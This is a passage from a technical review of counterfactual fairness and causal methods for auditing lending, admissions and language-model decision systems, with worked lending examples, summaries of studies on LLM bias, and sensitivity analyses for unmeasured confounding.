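They first argue that a counterfactually fair rule's decisions must have the same distribution in every group, because the rule relies on noise terms, which are independent of the protected attribute. They then claim that anyone can turn a rule that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by defining the hidden variable as the rule's own output. This output has the same distribution in every group, as a noise term should, and a rule that returns it gives the same decision when the attribute changes.

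In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-authored the original criterion, accepts the first part only for a special case, in which the rule uses only noise terms that are independent of the attribute. The lending example falls outside this case because the groups differ in age for reasons other than group membership. A rule that approved 70 per cent of older applicants and 50 per cent of younger ones would be counterfactually fair, but it would approve 62 per cent of group 0 and 58 per cent of group 1.

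Silva rejects the second part entirely. His counterexample is a score that measures people against their own group, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With normally distributed data, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the rule satisfies demographic parity. Now take the applicant from group 1 who earns £47,000, and suppose incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000 in both groups. She is £7,000 above her group's average of £40,000, so she scores 0.7. Her expected score in group 0 depends on the correlation between what a person would earn in one group and in the other:

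| Correlation | Expected income in group 0 | Expected score in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £57,000 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | £53,500 | 0.35 |
| 0 | £50,000 | 0 |

The rule passes in the first row and fails in the others. Since nobody earns an income in both groups, no data can reveal the correlation.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their second result doesn't hold for a causal model fixed in advance, and say they consider a modeller who can build the model to suit the rule. An auditor doesn't have that freedom. A model in which the lender's score is a basic trait of the applicant would be false, so Silva seems right on this point.

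Rosenblatt and Witter raise a more practical challenge by testing a simpler method. They found the percentile of each law student's predicted grade within the student's own group, then replaced the prediction with the grade at that percentile of the whole population. This had an error of about 0.92, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 in their rerun. It also kept students of the same group in their original order, whereas the causal methods changed the order a great deal. Silva replies that grades are so hard to predict from the law-school data that even ordinary predictions rank students very differently from their true results. Still, a lender whose causal model is mostly guesswork might do better with the simpler method, as long as it does not describe the result as counterfactually fair.

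*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) finds a narrower connection between the two criteria. It assumes that the record reveals a hidden trait, such as a student's ability, and that chance events, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, also affect the record. Its counterfactual keeps the ability and draws the chance events again. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of the same ability, which is a stronger requirement than overall parity. The auditor no longer needs to know how one person's luck would have carried over to the other group, but the test becomes less individual. If the auditor of Rule 2 kept only age and redrew income in both groups, the test would show the same eight-point loss for every member of group 1, whatever their actual income.

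### Policies that nobody would choose

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a decision-maker has to obey such a criterion. The paper simulates a college with 100,000 applicants and a limited number of places. The college sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and scores. The admissions officers all want more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, but they disagree about how much weight to give diversity.

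The only policies that satisfied counterfactual fairness were lotteries that gave every applicant the same chance. Other policies with the same number of places produced more graduates and a more diverse class, so every officer would have preferred them. Economists call such lotteries Pareto dominated, meaning that there is an alternative that nobody likes less and somebody likes more.

The lending example shows where the lottery comes from. Take older applicants, and assume monotonicity:

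1. Someone with a high income in group 1 would also have had one in group 0, so the rule must give high earners in both groups the same chance of approval.
2. Someone with a low income in group 0 would also have had one in group 1, so low earners in both groups must have the same chance too.
3. Someone with a low income in group 1 would have had a high income in group 0 with probability one half. Their chance must therefore be halfway between the chances of low and high earners in group 0.
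4. By step 2, their chance also equals that of low earners in group 0. It can only be both if low and high earners have the same chance.

The same holds for younger applicants, so a fair lender could consider only age. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies when a person with any given record could have had any other record if they had been in the other group, except that variables the attribute doesn't affect would stay the same. In their college example, if the application included age, the college would have to admit students by age alone.

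They note an exception for cases where changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount. The college could then set thresholds that differed by that amount. The applicant with £47,000 was in this position, because her income would have been exactly £10,000 higher in group 0. They expect such uniform shifts to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

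They also prove that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness are Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, and the theorem doesn't show how many graduates or disadvantaged students a college would lose. It also applies only to people who judge a policy by its results, so someone who values equal treatment for its own sake might still choose the lottery.

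Silva does not discuss this paper, but he says that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness to guarantee Pareto optimality has seriously misunderstood it. In his view, counterfactual fairness filters the information a prediction may use. A college can make a fair prediction first and then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds, when it decides whom to admit. Separating the prediction from the decision helps designers more than auditors, because a final decision that takes other aims into account may fail the test that the prediction passed.

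Other researchers have accepted the result and looked for different criteria. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate it would have if the college did not exist. Many Pareto-optimal policies can satisfy this criterion. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) gives an example in which every counterfactually fair policy seems intuitively unfair, and proposes examining the decision-maker's goal.

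These objections apply to enforcing counterfactual fairness, which an auditor does not have to do. The auditor can report that the older applicant loses 20 to 40 points because of Rule 2 without recommending that the lender ignore income.

### Legitimate qualifications

The original criterion counts every effect of the protected attribute, including its effects on qualifications that a decision-maker may have good reason to consider. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in a model of Berkeley without hidden common causes, a counterfactually fair admissions process must satisfy demographic parity. The invented university has a seven-point gap, so it fails the criterion even though both its departments treat men and women identically.

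Kusner and his co-authors anticipated this problem and included a path-dependent version in their supplement. The auditor decides which paths are unfair and keeps variables that aren't on any of them at their actual values. At Berkeley, an auditor who thought applicants chose their department freely would keep each applicant's department the same and change only their sex.

If the auditor in the lending example accepts the path through income, the older applicant keeps her low income in both worlds. Rule 2 then passes, with an approval probability of 0.4 either way, and Rule 1 fails by ten points. The flip test gives the same results, since it is the special case of the path-dependent test in which the auditor accepts every mediator.

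The business-necessity test described earlier is an intermediate position, because it accepts a path only if the path's effect on the score matches its effect on the real outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2024) refines this test by separating the effect on the score from the extra effect of turning the score into a yes-or-no decision. This extra effect can be large. For example, if a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, a person whose chance falls from 51 to 49 per cent goes from certain approval to certain rejection. Strong business necessity allows the lender to leave this extra effect unconstrained, while weak business necessity restricts it.

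The objection is harder to answer when a risk is both unfair and real. Silva imagines a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against her ethnic group. Their prejudice makes her more likely to default, and a counterfactually fair prediction would discount that extra risk. If the bank lends to her and the business fails, she may end up in debt. Silva suggests that the bank could first use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction. He also argues that applicants should not bear the whole cost of failure, and proposes that governments or charities share the risk of such loans.

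## Auditing language models that make or inform decisions

The lender's rules so far have used coded fields for age, income and sometimes ethnic group. A language model in their place would take an application letter or a case file as input, so the auditor has to turn each row of the population model into text, and the wording may affect the decision. A language model can also infer facts that the text leaves out, using associations between group, age and income learned in training. These associations may differ from those in the auditor's tables.

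Such guesses can widen a gap even when the rule ignores group. Suppose an application gives the applicant's group and age but not their income, so the model guesses it and then applies Rule 2. If the guesses match the tables, the gap is still 11.6 points. If they exaggerate the income difference between the groups, so that the probability of guessing a high income is 0.6 + 0.2Z − 0.4A, the part of the gap that comes from income doubles from 8 to 16 points, and the whole gap grows to 19.6 points.

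Models can also guess the protected attribute. In *BiasCause*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 only a person's name and asked for a suitable job, a university subject or a personality trait. Every model gave the correct answer, that a name is not enough to tell, less than 15 per cent of the time. The models also had to draw the causal graph behind each answer. In 46 to 63 per cent of the wrong answers, the graph contained a false causal link, such as one from name to gender, and also used gender or race to explain the answer. The graphs are only suggestive evidence, because a graph that a model draws on request may not describe how it reached its answer. Newer models may also behave differently.

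### From a profile to a decision

An audit of a language model adds some steps to the sampling procedure for the lending rules:

1. Draw a profile from the population model, and keep its noise terms if the audit will include counterfactuals.
2. Turn the profile into a résumé or case file, using a fixed template or a second language model.
3. Check that the text still states the sampled values.
4. Submit the text with the same instructions that the operator uses.
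5. Extract the decision from the answer.

A model may give different answers to the same file, so an auditor needs to query it repeatedly to test one applicant. If the model only answers yes or no, estimating the file's approval probability to within ten points takes up to 96 queries.

Extracting the decision can introduce errors too. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B as a mortgage underwriter and blocked every output except the letters A for approval and B for denial. This gives clean data, but it stops the model from refusing or requesting more information, which it might do more often for one group. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann think this was probably because A is more common than B in its training text. Auditors can guard against this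 by swapping the letters' meanings in half the queries.

### When the writer changes the facts

A language model that writes up profiles may replace an unusual combination of facts with a more typical one. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, measured this with a medical benchmark. They drew patients from a causal model with 37 variables, had a language model write up each patient, and extracted the values from the text. If any value was wrong, their program told the writer which one and requested another version, up to ten times. They counted a profile as typical or atypical according to its probability under the causal model:

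| Writer | Profile | All values correct at first attempt | After up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Typical | 82% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Atypical | 18% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Typical | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | Atypical | 5% | 58% |

Simply discarding the failures would distort the population. If φ(v) is the chance that the writer gets profile v right, the share of v among the remaining files is proportional to P(v) × φ(v), so rare profiles become rarer.

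This could distort a fairness audit. Suppose the writer gets 82 per cent of low incomes and 18 per cent of high incomes right in group 1, and never makes mistakes about group 0. Among the surviving files, the share of group 1 with a high income would fall from 48 to 17 per cent. Rule 2 would approve 40.1 per cent of these applicants instead of 53.2 per cent, and the approval gap between the groups would appear to be 24.7 points instead of 11.6. If the writer got 99 per cent of low incomes and 88 per cent of high incomes right, the gap would appear to be 12.8 points.

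Cheng and colleagues recommend logging every failure so that the auditor can give more weight to surviving files of the kinds that often fail. They also found that showing the smaller model three correct examples of similar atypical profiles raised its success rate on such profiles from 58 to 74 per cent. A form with four fields should be much easier to write up than a patient with 37 variables. A fixed template would avoid the problem entirely, but it would produce text that looks less like real applications.

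### Counterfactual CVs

To test an individual case, the auditor needs two versions of the same person's file. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated such pairs in *LIBERTy* for several tasks, including CV screening. Their structural causal model produces an applicant's race, gender, age, education, work experience and other characteristics, and a rating of the applicant's quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a personal statement using these values, a template based on a real statement, and a persona that supplies details such as the applicant's motivation.

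To make the counterfactual version, the researchers change one attribute, keep all the noise terms, and recompute everything the attribute affects. GPT-4o then writes the new profile using the same template and persona, with its randomness turned off. If they change the applicant's gender to female, her education and experience may also change, because gender affects both in the causal model.

The researchers measured a model's sensitivity to each change by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible ratings. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 2 is the maximum:

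| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect in the causal model | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that developers trained these models to rely less on demographic characteristics. The evidence is mixed, because in another of their tasks, predicting violence against nurses at work, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, well above the true effect of 0.48. The scores also don't separate direct from indirect effects. In the CV data, gender affects the rating only through variables such as education and experience, so a screener that ignored gender and judged only those qualifications could still score above zero. Because the scores use absolute values, they also don't show which group benefits.

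An easier method is to have a language model edit the original text to reflect the changed attribute. Toker and her co-authors used such edits to estimate the effects of their structural counterfactuals, with an average error of 0.55, where 0 would be perfect. Looking up the most similar existing text with the desired attribute did better, with an error of 0.34 for the best version. An auditor who has a model rewrite a man's CV as a woman's should not assume that the result matches what the causal model would have produced.

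### Separating the writer from the judge

GPT-4o wrote the CVs in this experiment and was also one of the models that judged them. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that a model may prefer text in its own style, which would distort the measured bias. They recommend using models from different families to write and judge the CVs, but they did not test how much difference this makes. Their own example avoids the problem by scoring each CV on its similarity to the job description, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers.

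The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, also separate qualifications from identity. They first ask a language model to write résumés with no name, age or other personal details. Only some of the résumés fit the job, so the audit can detect unfair promotions as well as unfair rejections. They then ask the model to add personal details without changing the qualifications.

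Their example covers five jobs, 100 neutral résumés and nine variants of each résumé. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set. Measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave some borderline results. One of these was for the neutral résumés, so a borderline result need not be related to demographics.

Three details would make the method less informative in a real audit:

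- Each variant changes several attributes at once. One is a young woman with a disability who lives very far away and speaks French and Arabic, so a lower score could not be attributed to any one of these.
- The software ranks each résumé only against others of the same variant. If it took the same number of points off every older woman's score, their order would not change, and measures based on ranks or shortlists would miss the penalty.
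- To check that the qualifications stayed the same, the researchers compare the score of each variant with that of the neutral résumé. Because this is the score under audit, a change could mean either altered qualifications or bias. It would be better to extract the qualifications from both texts with a separate program and compare them directly.

### Replacing real mechanisms with the model's

The methods above take the population from the auditor's tables. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, instead examines the population that a language model produces when it fills in missing facts. He starts from real survey data and replaces the real mechanisms with the model's in three stages:

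1. The model supplies only the outcome. Everything else comes from the survey.
2. The model supplies the mediators and the outcome. The protected attribute and the confounders come from the survey.
3. The model supplies everything.

At each stage, he calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects with the same formula he used to split the lender's gap. The formula has three factors, one each for the outcome, the mediators and the confounders, and here each factor can come from either the survey or the model. Comparing successive stages shows which of the model's mechanisms changes an effect.

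Plečko applied this to three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 rows from each. Two compare Black and Hispanic respondents with white respondents, with monthly marijuana use and diabetes as the outcomes. The third compares women with men, with earning less than $50,000 a year as the outcome. The prompts list the known facts about a person, name the missing ones with their possible values, and request a short story that mentions them all. Llama 3.3 70B then extracts the values from the story. A human annotator checked 140 of these extracted values. The annotator could not determine the value from the story in 4.9 per cent of cases, and agreed with Llama in 96.4 per cent of the rest.

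He tested ten models whose weights anyone can download. Each has 27 effects, since there are three kinds of effect, three stages and three surveys. A model amplifies an effect if it makes the effect larger in the same direction, dampens it if it makes it smaller, and reverses it if the sign changes:

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
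| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

Plečko describes these percentages as shares of the effects that disadvantage the protected group, but they fit a total of all 27. They also don't account for sampling error. Three of the nine real effects are too small to distinguish from zero. For example, the effect of race on marijuana use through education and income is 0.2 ± 0.7 points. Calling a model's effect a reversal means little when the direction of the real effect is unknown, which is the case for nine of each model's 27 labels.

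Plečko's two case studies are more informative because they include 95 per cent intervals. Positive numbers mean more marijuana use or diabetes among Black and Hispanic people:

| Supplied by the model | Gemma 3 27B, direct effect on marijuana use | Qwen 3.5 27B, indirect effect on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Mediators and outcome | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
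| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic people are less likely to use marijuana than white people of the same age, sex, education and income. This difference reverses when Gemma supplies education and income as well as marijuana use. When Gemma also supplies race, age and sex, the interval is too wide to determine the direction of the difference.

When Qwen supplies everything, it still reverses the effect of differences in education, income, weight and exercise. In the survey, these differences raise the diabetes rate of Black and Hispanic people by 2.7 points, but in Qwen's stories they lower it by 6.3. The direct effect also changes sign, from 5.7 ± 2.0 to −1.8 ± 1.6. Most of that change comes at the first stage, when Qwen supplies only the diagnosis and the direct effect falls to 0.2 ± 2.1. The spurious effect, which lowers the rate for Black and Hispanic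 people in the survey because they are younger on average, shrinks from −5.2 ± 1.3 to −1.6 ± 3.3.

Plečko picked these examples from 270 effects, so one or two could look impressive by chance. This may be true of Gemma's 4.3 points, but chance is unlikely to explain Qwen's −6.3, which is about eight standard errors from zero.

These numbers measure what the models write about invented people, not how the same models would decide on real applicants whose files contain all the relevant facts. A model could write stories full of stereotypes and still approve loans on income alone. The results matter more when a model fills gaps in a file, writes a summary for a human decision-maker, or generates the test population for an audit.

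Models from the same family were also no more similar on average than expected by chance, so it is risky to assume that related models behave alike. Llama 3 8B, for example, was closest to Ministral 3 8B, which comes from a different developer. Plečko left out closed models because of the cost, although the method only requires querying them. His results are therefore a poor guide to the much stronger models that companies now offer.

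### Changing only the name

Most audits of language models use a simpler design, comparing two prompts that are identical except for a name. Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each with one name typical of white Americans and one typical of Black Americans. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27 per cent of applications with white-sounding names and 27.13 per cent with Black-sounding names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white-sounding name and 10 the Black-sounding one (p = 0.83). Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B also showed no significant difference.

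Pairing reduces the 95 per cent margin of error to about 0.6 points, compared with 3.2 for two unrelated samples of 1,500 applications. The study is therefore good evidence that the names had almost no average effect on Gemma's decisions with this prompt.

A name swap estimates the direct effect of whatever the name signals, averaged over the auditor's mix of applications. It corresponds to Leavitt's all-else-equal effect, so it includes anything the model infers from the name, such as an income missing from the file. It misses the effects of differences already in the file. If names revealed the applicant's group in the lending example, a swap would detect the ten-point penalty in Rule 1 but nothing in Rule 2, even though Rule 2 has an 11.6-point gap.

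The average effect of a name swap also depends on the mix of applications if a model penalises a group only in some circumstances. The third lending rule, for example, took 20 points from members of group 1 with high incomes and nothing from the others. A name swap would show an average effect of 14.4 points if applicants had group 0's mix of incomes, but ten points if half of them had high incomes. Tripathy and Buckmann drew incomes and locations at random, so their two groups do not differ in income as real groups might.

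The result also depends on the prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for prompts that would disadvantage applicants with Black-sounding names. The most effective prompt never mentioned race, but it led Gemma to approve 37.6 per cent of applicants with white-sounding names and 10.0 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. They also found that Gemma's internal calculations differ between the two sets of names even when its decisions do not. An auditor should therefore test the operator's exact prompt and retest whenever the operator changes it.

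Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in sentences whose wording already determined the right answer. For example, a sentence about undisclosed business ties indicates a conflict of interest whichever politician it names. The models tended to favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, and Western and wealthier countries over others. Training to follow instructions reduced these differences, but they were greater in larger models.

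GPT-5.1 had written the test sentences, so Elbouanani and colleagues checked whether sentences from news articles, social media posts and other real sources gave similar results. For the basic version of Llama 3 70B, the correlation between the two sets of bias scores was between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the source and language. For the version trained to follow instructions, it was 0.80 on English financial text. These results are encouraging for auditors who rely on synthetic text, but GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the real sentences where necessary to remove details such as gender or location, which probably made them more like the synthetic ones. Because the researchers standardised their scores, the correlations show that the same names do well or badly in both kinds of text, but not that the effects are equally large. The study also did not directly examine job or loan applicants.

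### Writing from a repaired population

One remedy for unwanted disparities in a model's stories is to stop the model from choosing the facts. In the method of Okanović and colleagues, a program identifies which characteristics are given in a prompt and which are requested. It takes an existing causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one, and the user decides which effects to remove. The program then adjusts survey data to remove those effects, draws the requested values from the adjusted data, and gives them to the language model as fixed facts to write up.

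The adjustment keeps each person's rank. For example, someone with a higher income than 30 per cent of comparable people in their own group is assigned the income at the same position in the reference group. Users can exempt paths through a variable such as education if they consider them justified.

The researchers tested the method with four models on three US surveys and an artificial population. They measured the effects on the final outcome, such as salary, and on an earlier one, such as type of employer. The effect they were trying to remove shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, and in the other seven it was already below one point. When they removed all three effects, the average gap in the final outcomes fell from 6.6 to 0.5 points. When they exempted education in a test on the artificial population, the gap in low salaries fell only from 9.3 to about 4.2 points, as expected if education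 accounts for part of the gap.

Drawing the values outside the model seems essential. The researchers also tried putting the correct survey probabilities in the prompt and letting the model choose the values. This reduced Qwen3 4B's average error in the final gaps from 10.3 to 1.7 points, but increased Llama 3 8B's from 4.1 to 12.4. With values drawn outside the model, both had errors of less than 0.7 points. When the models wrote stories from the supplied values, 98.7 to 99.99 per cent of the values extracted from the stories matched the ones supplied.

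The method can also handle requests in the opposite direction, such as guessing a person's group from their income. In the lending example, 40 per cent of older people belong to group 1, but the share is 33 per cent among those with high incomes and 57 per cent among those with low incomes. After a full repair, income gives no information about group once age is known, so the program would draw group 1 with a probability of 40 per cent for every older person.

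Okanović and colleagues note that the method needs representative data and a credible causal graph. It also repairs only the generated profiles, not the model's own decisions. If a real applicant supplies facts that their group membership has already affected, such as their education, a full repair would have to overwrite them. That might be acceptable in a story but not in a loan application.

Auditors can use repaired profiles to isolate a system's direct use of the protected attribute. If all effects were removed from the lending population, Rule 1 would still have a ten-point gap and Rule 2 would have none. Auditors could not use that population to measure the gap real applicants face, because it lacks the income and age differences that cause Rule 2's 11.6-point gap.

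## Checking whether the verdict survives other assumptions

Rule 2, the lending rule that does not use the applicant's ethnic group, passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.82. That ratio depends on the assumed incomes, which a real auditor would take from a survey or an expert. The auditor can vary the tables, the graph and the assumptions about hidden causes to find out how wrong these would have to be to reverse the verdict.

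### Varying the tables

The income table assumes that high incomes are 20 percentage points less common in group 1 than among people of the same age in group 0. Call this difference d, and keep Rule 2, both groups' ages and group 0's incomes fixed. Group 0's approval rate stays at 64.8 per cent, and group 1's is 0.612 − 0.4d:

| Income difference | Group 1 approved | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
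| 0 points | 61.2% | −3.6 points | 0.94 |
| 20 points | 53.2% | −11.6 points | 0.82 |
| 23.4 points | 51.8% | −13.0 points | 0.80 |
| 40 points | 45.2% | −19.6 points | 0.70 |

The verdict flips at a break-even value of about 23 points. This value hardly depends on how the auditor varies the table. If the auditor raises group 0's incomes and lowers group 1's, keeping the share of all applicants with high incomes at 60 per cent, the break-even value is 23.8 points.

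Rule 1, which takes ten points from every member of group 1, has a ratio of 0.79 even if the groups have equal incomes at each age. We can therefore be much more confident that Rule 1 fails than that Rule 2 passes.

The break-even value for income also depends on the age table:

| Older people in group 1 | Break-even income difference |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 points |
| 30% | 19 points |
| 40% (assumed) | 23 points |
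| 50% | 28 points |
| 60% (same as group 0) | 32 points |

Varying one table at a time can miss errors that add up. Suppose 35 rather than 40 per cent of group 1 is older, or the income difference is 22 rather than 20 points. Rule 2 still passes with either change alone, but with both the ratio is 0.795 and it fails.

Rule 2 has exactly the same gap in the alternative lending population, which had the same totals but much poorer older people in group 1, because the rule adds points for age and income separately. But the points system that approved only older people with high incomes would approve 56 per cent of group 0 and 16 per cent of group 1 in that population, instead of 48 and 24 per cent. An auditor of a system that rewards combinations of attributes therefore has to vary how often those attributes occur together, as well as their totals. In a real example, FairSquare proved the same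 decision tree fair under one population model and unfair under another.

### Reporting a break-even value

A break-even value is useful only next to an estimate of the true value. Suppose the income difference comes from a survey of 500 people in each group, half of them older. The 95 per cent margin is about 5.8 points, so the difference could plausibly be anything from 14 to 26 points. The auditor could then write:

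Assuming that 40 per cent of group 1 is older, Rule 2 passes the four-fifths test if the income difference between people of the same age is below 23 points. The survey estimate is 20 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 14 to 26, so the survey is not precise enough to show whether the rule passes.

This is more informative than "0.82, pass", and a reader with better income data can work out the verdict without repeating the audit. A survey of about 1,500 people per group could settle the verdict. It would narrow the margin to 3.4 points, just enough to put the whole interval below the break-even value if the estimate stayed at 20.

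If the break-even value had been 35 points, the auditor could have reported that the pass verdict holds for any plausible income difference. The verdict might still depend on another assumption, so each important assumption needs its own break-even value.

### Varying the graph

If the tables keep the same joint distribution, changing the graph does not affect the size of the gap, but it can change how the gap is divided into causal effects. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, so an auditor cannot check every alternative by hand.

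Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, automate the comparison. The auditor states only what they are sure of, such as which variables come first or which arrows are impossible. The program then:

1. draws a new sample, with replacement, from the training data;
2. runs a search algorithm on that sample, and lists every graph that fits equally well and respects the auditor's restrictions;
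3. fits a structural causal model to each graph;
4. changes each test person's protected attribute in each model and submits the result to the classifier;
5. repeats all this, usually 100 times, and reports how often the prediction switches, with an interval across the graphs.

They first tried it on artificial data with a binary group and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, which a classifier used to predict a yes-or-no outcome. These are the results for logistic regression. The switch rate is the share of negative predictions that became positive when the group changed from 0 to 1:

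| Restriction | Graphs | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 21% | 0–60% |
| Group comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 58% | 50–67% |
| No arrow from group to X₂ | 100 | 18% | 0–59% |
| No arrow from group to X₁ | 209 | 0.4% | 0–7% |

With no restrictions on the graph, the auditor could not tell whether the classifier was fair. Fixing the order of the variables made it look clearly unfair, but forbidding a single arrow made it look almost perfectly fair, with a narrow interval. The interval measures how much the result varies across the permitted graphs, so it can be narrow even when the auditor's restriction is wrong.

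Valério and colleagues suggest that greater disagreement among the graphs after adding a restriction is a sign that the data do not support it. The sign was ambiguous in this test because forbidding the arrow to X₁ increased disagreement about the whole graph but reduced it for the part that descends from the group, which matters most.

They also trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to precede every other variable and not to affect one another. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, 27 to 42 per cent would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. Among Black defendants predicted to reoffend, 28 to 39 per cent would have been predicted not to reoffend had they been white.

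One of the COMPAS intervals ran from 28.8 to 28.8 per cent. This is far too narrow to reflect the total uncertainty, because the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and the researchers used linear equations throughout. On the Adult census data, the verdict again depended on the restrictions. The results without them pointed to no discrimination, with great uncertainty, but those with an order imposed showed unfairness against women with high confidence. These restrictions are easy to defend, since occupation does not determine a person's sex.

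### Partly known graphs

Sometimes the auditor can reach a verdict without choosing a graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) builds on the result that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables the protected attribute does not affect. According to Valério and colleagues, the paper gives a test for finding such variables even when the direction of some arrows is unknown. A system that uses only those variables passes under every graph that remains possible.

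This is most useful when nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute, which is usually a reasonable assumption for race in a lending audit. Every link that involves race must then point away from it. Suppose race affects income, and income has a link of unknown direction to working hours, which have no link to race. Among people with the same income, race and hours would normally be associated if hours affected income, but not if income affected hours. Auditors can therefore determine the direction from the data, and the same reasoning applies to links further down the graph.

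With enough data and no hidden common causes, the auditor can find everything race affects, even if the order of some mediators remains unknown, though that order still matters for path-specific effects. This conclusion doesn't hold for an attribute such as disability, because a person's occupation can cause it.

### Hidden common causes

An unrecorded cause of both group and income would make part of Rule 2's eight-point income effect spurious. The auditor cannot estimate the influence of such a cause from the records, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the verdict.

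Suppose the cause is region of birth, and 70 per cent of group 1 but only 30 per cent of group 0 were born in poor regions. If being born in a poor region lowered the chance of a high income by 25 points at every age, it would account for 10 of the 20 points between the groups (0.4 × 25). Four of the eight points would then be spurious. For all eight to be spurious, being born in a poor region would need to lower the chance by 50 points. An expert on regional incomes could probably judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

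Statisticians have reasoned like this since at least Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues extended the idea to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). As in the Level 3 law-school model, their predictor uses what is left of students' earlier grades and test scores after subtracting the effects of their causes. The predictor is fair if the leftover parts are independent. If a hidden factor such as family support affects both grades and test scores, the leftover parts are correlated, and the model may have subtracted the wrong amount.

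The researchers fit the predictor as if there were no correlation, then refit the causal model with a chosen correlation p. They use the second model to generate each student's counterfactual record and feed that record to the original predictor. The average squared change in the prediction is the unfairness that the hidden factor would cause. They also describe the reverse calculation. The auditor picks an unacceptable level of unfairness, finds the smallest p that could produce it, and asks experts whether a correlation that strong is believable.

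In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then jumped again. The researchers suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first jump and numerical problems caused the second. In another example, they predicted the health of National Health Service staff from three measures of satisfaction and allowed all three leftover parts to be correlated.

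In both datasets, they found less unfairness in the fair predictor than in ordinary predictors, even with strong hidden correlations. But they used different measures for the two, which weakens the comparison. For the fair predictor, they measured how much predictions changed when race changed, while for the ordinary ones they measured how far predictions were from the fair predictor's.

### Bounds on causal effects

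*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects. Its sensitivity parameter, Γ, limits how unevenly a hidden factor can be distributed. With two groups, no value of the factor can be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other, among people with the same observed confounders. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

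In the lending example, let p be the share of group 1 with a high income at a given age. If people of that age in group 0 had belonged to group 1, the share with high incomes would be between

max[p/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − p)] and min[Γp, 1 − (1 − p)/Γ]

With Γ = 1.5, this is 27 to 60 per cent for younger people and 40 to 73 per cent for older people. Weighted by group 0's ages, the range is 35 to 68 per cent, compared with the 72 per cent who actually have high incomes. A high income is worth 40 points under Rule 2, so the loss through income is between 1.6 and 14.9 points:

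| Γ | Approval points lost through income |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.1 to 11.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 to 14.9 |
| 2 | −1.6 to 18.4 |

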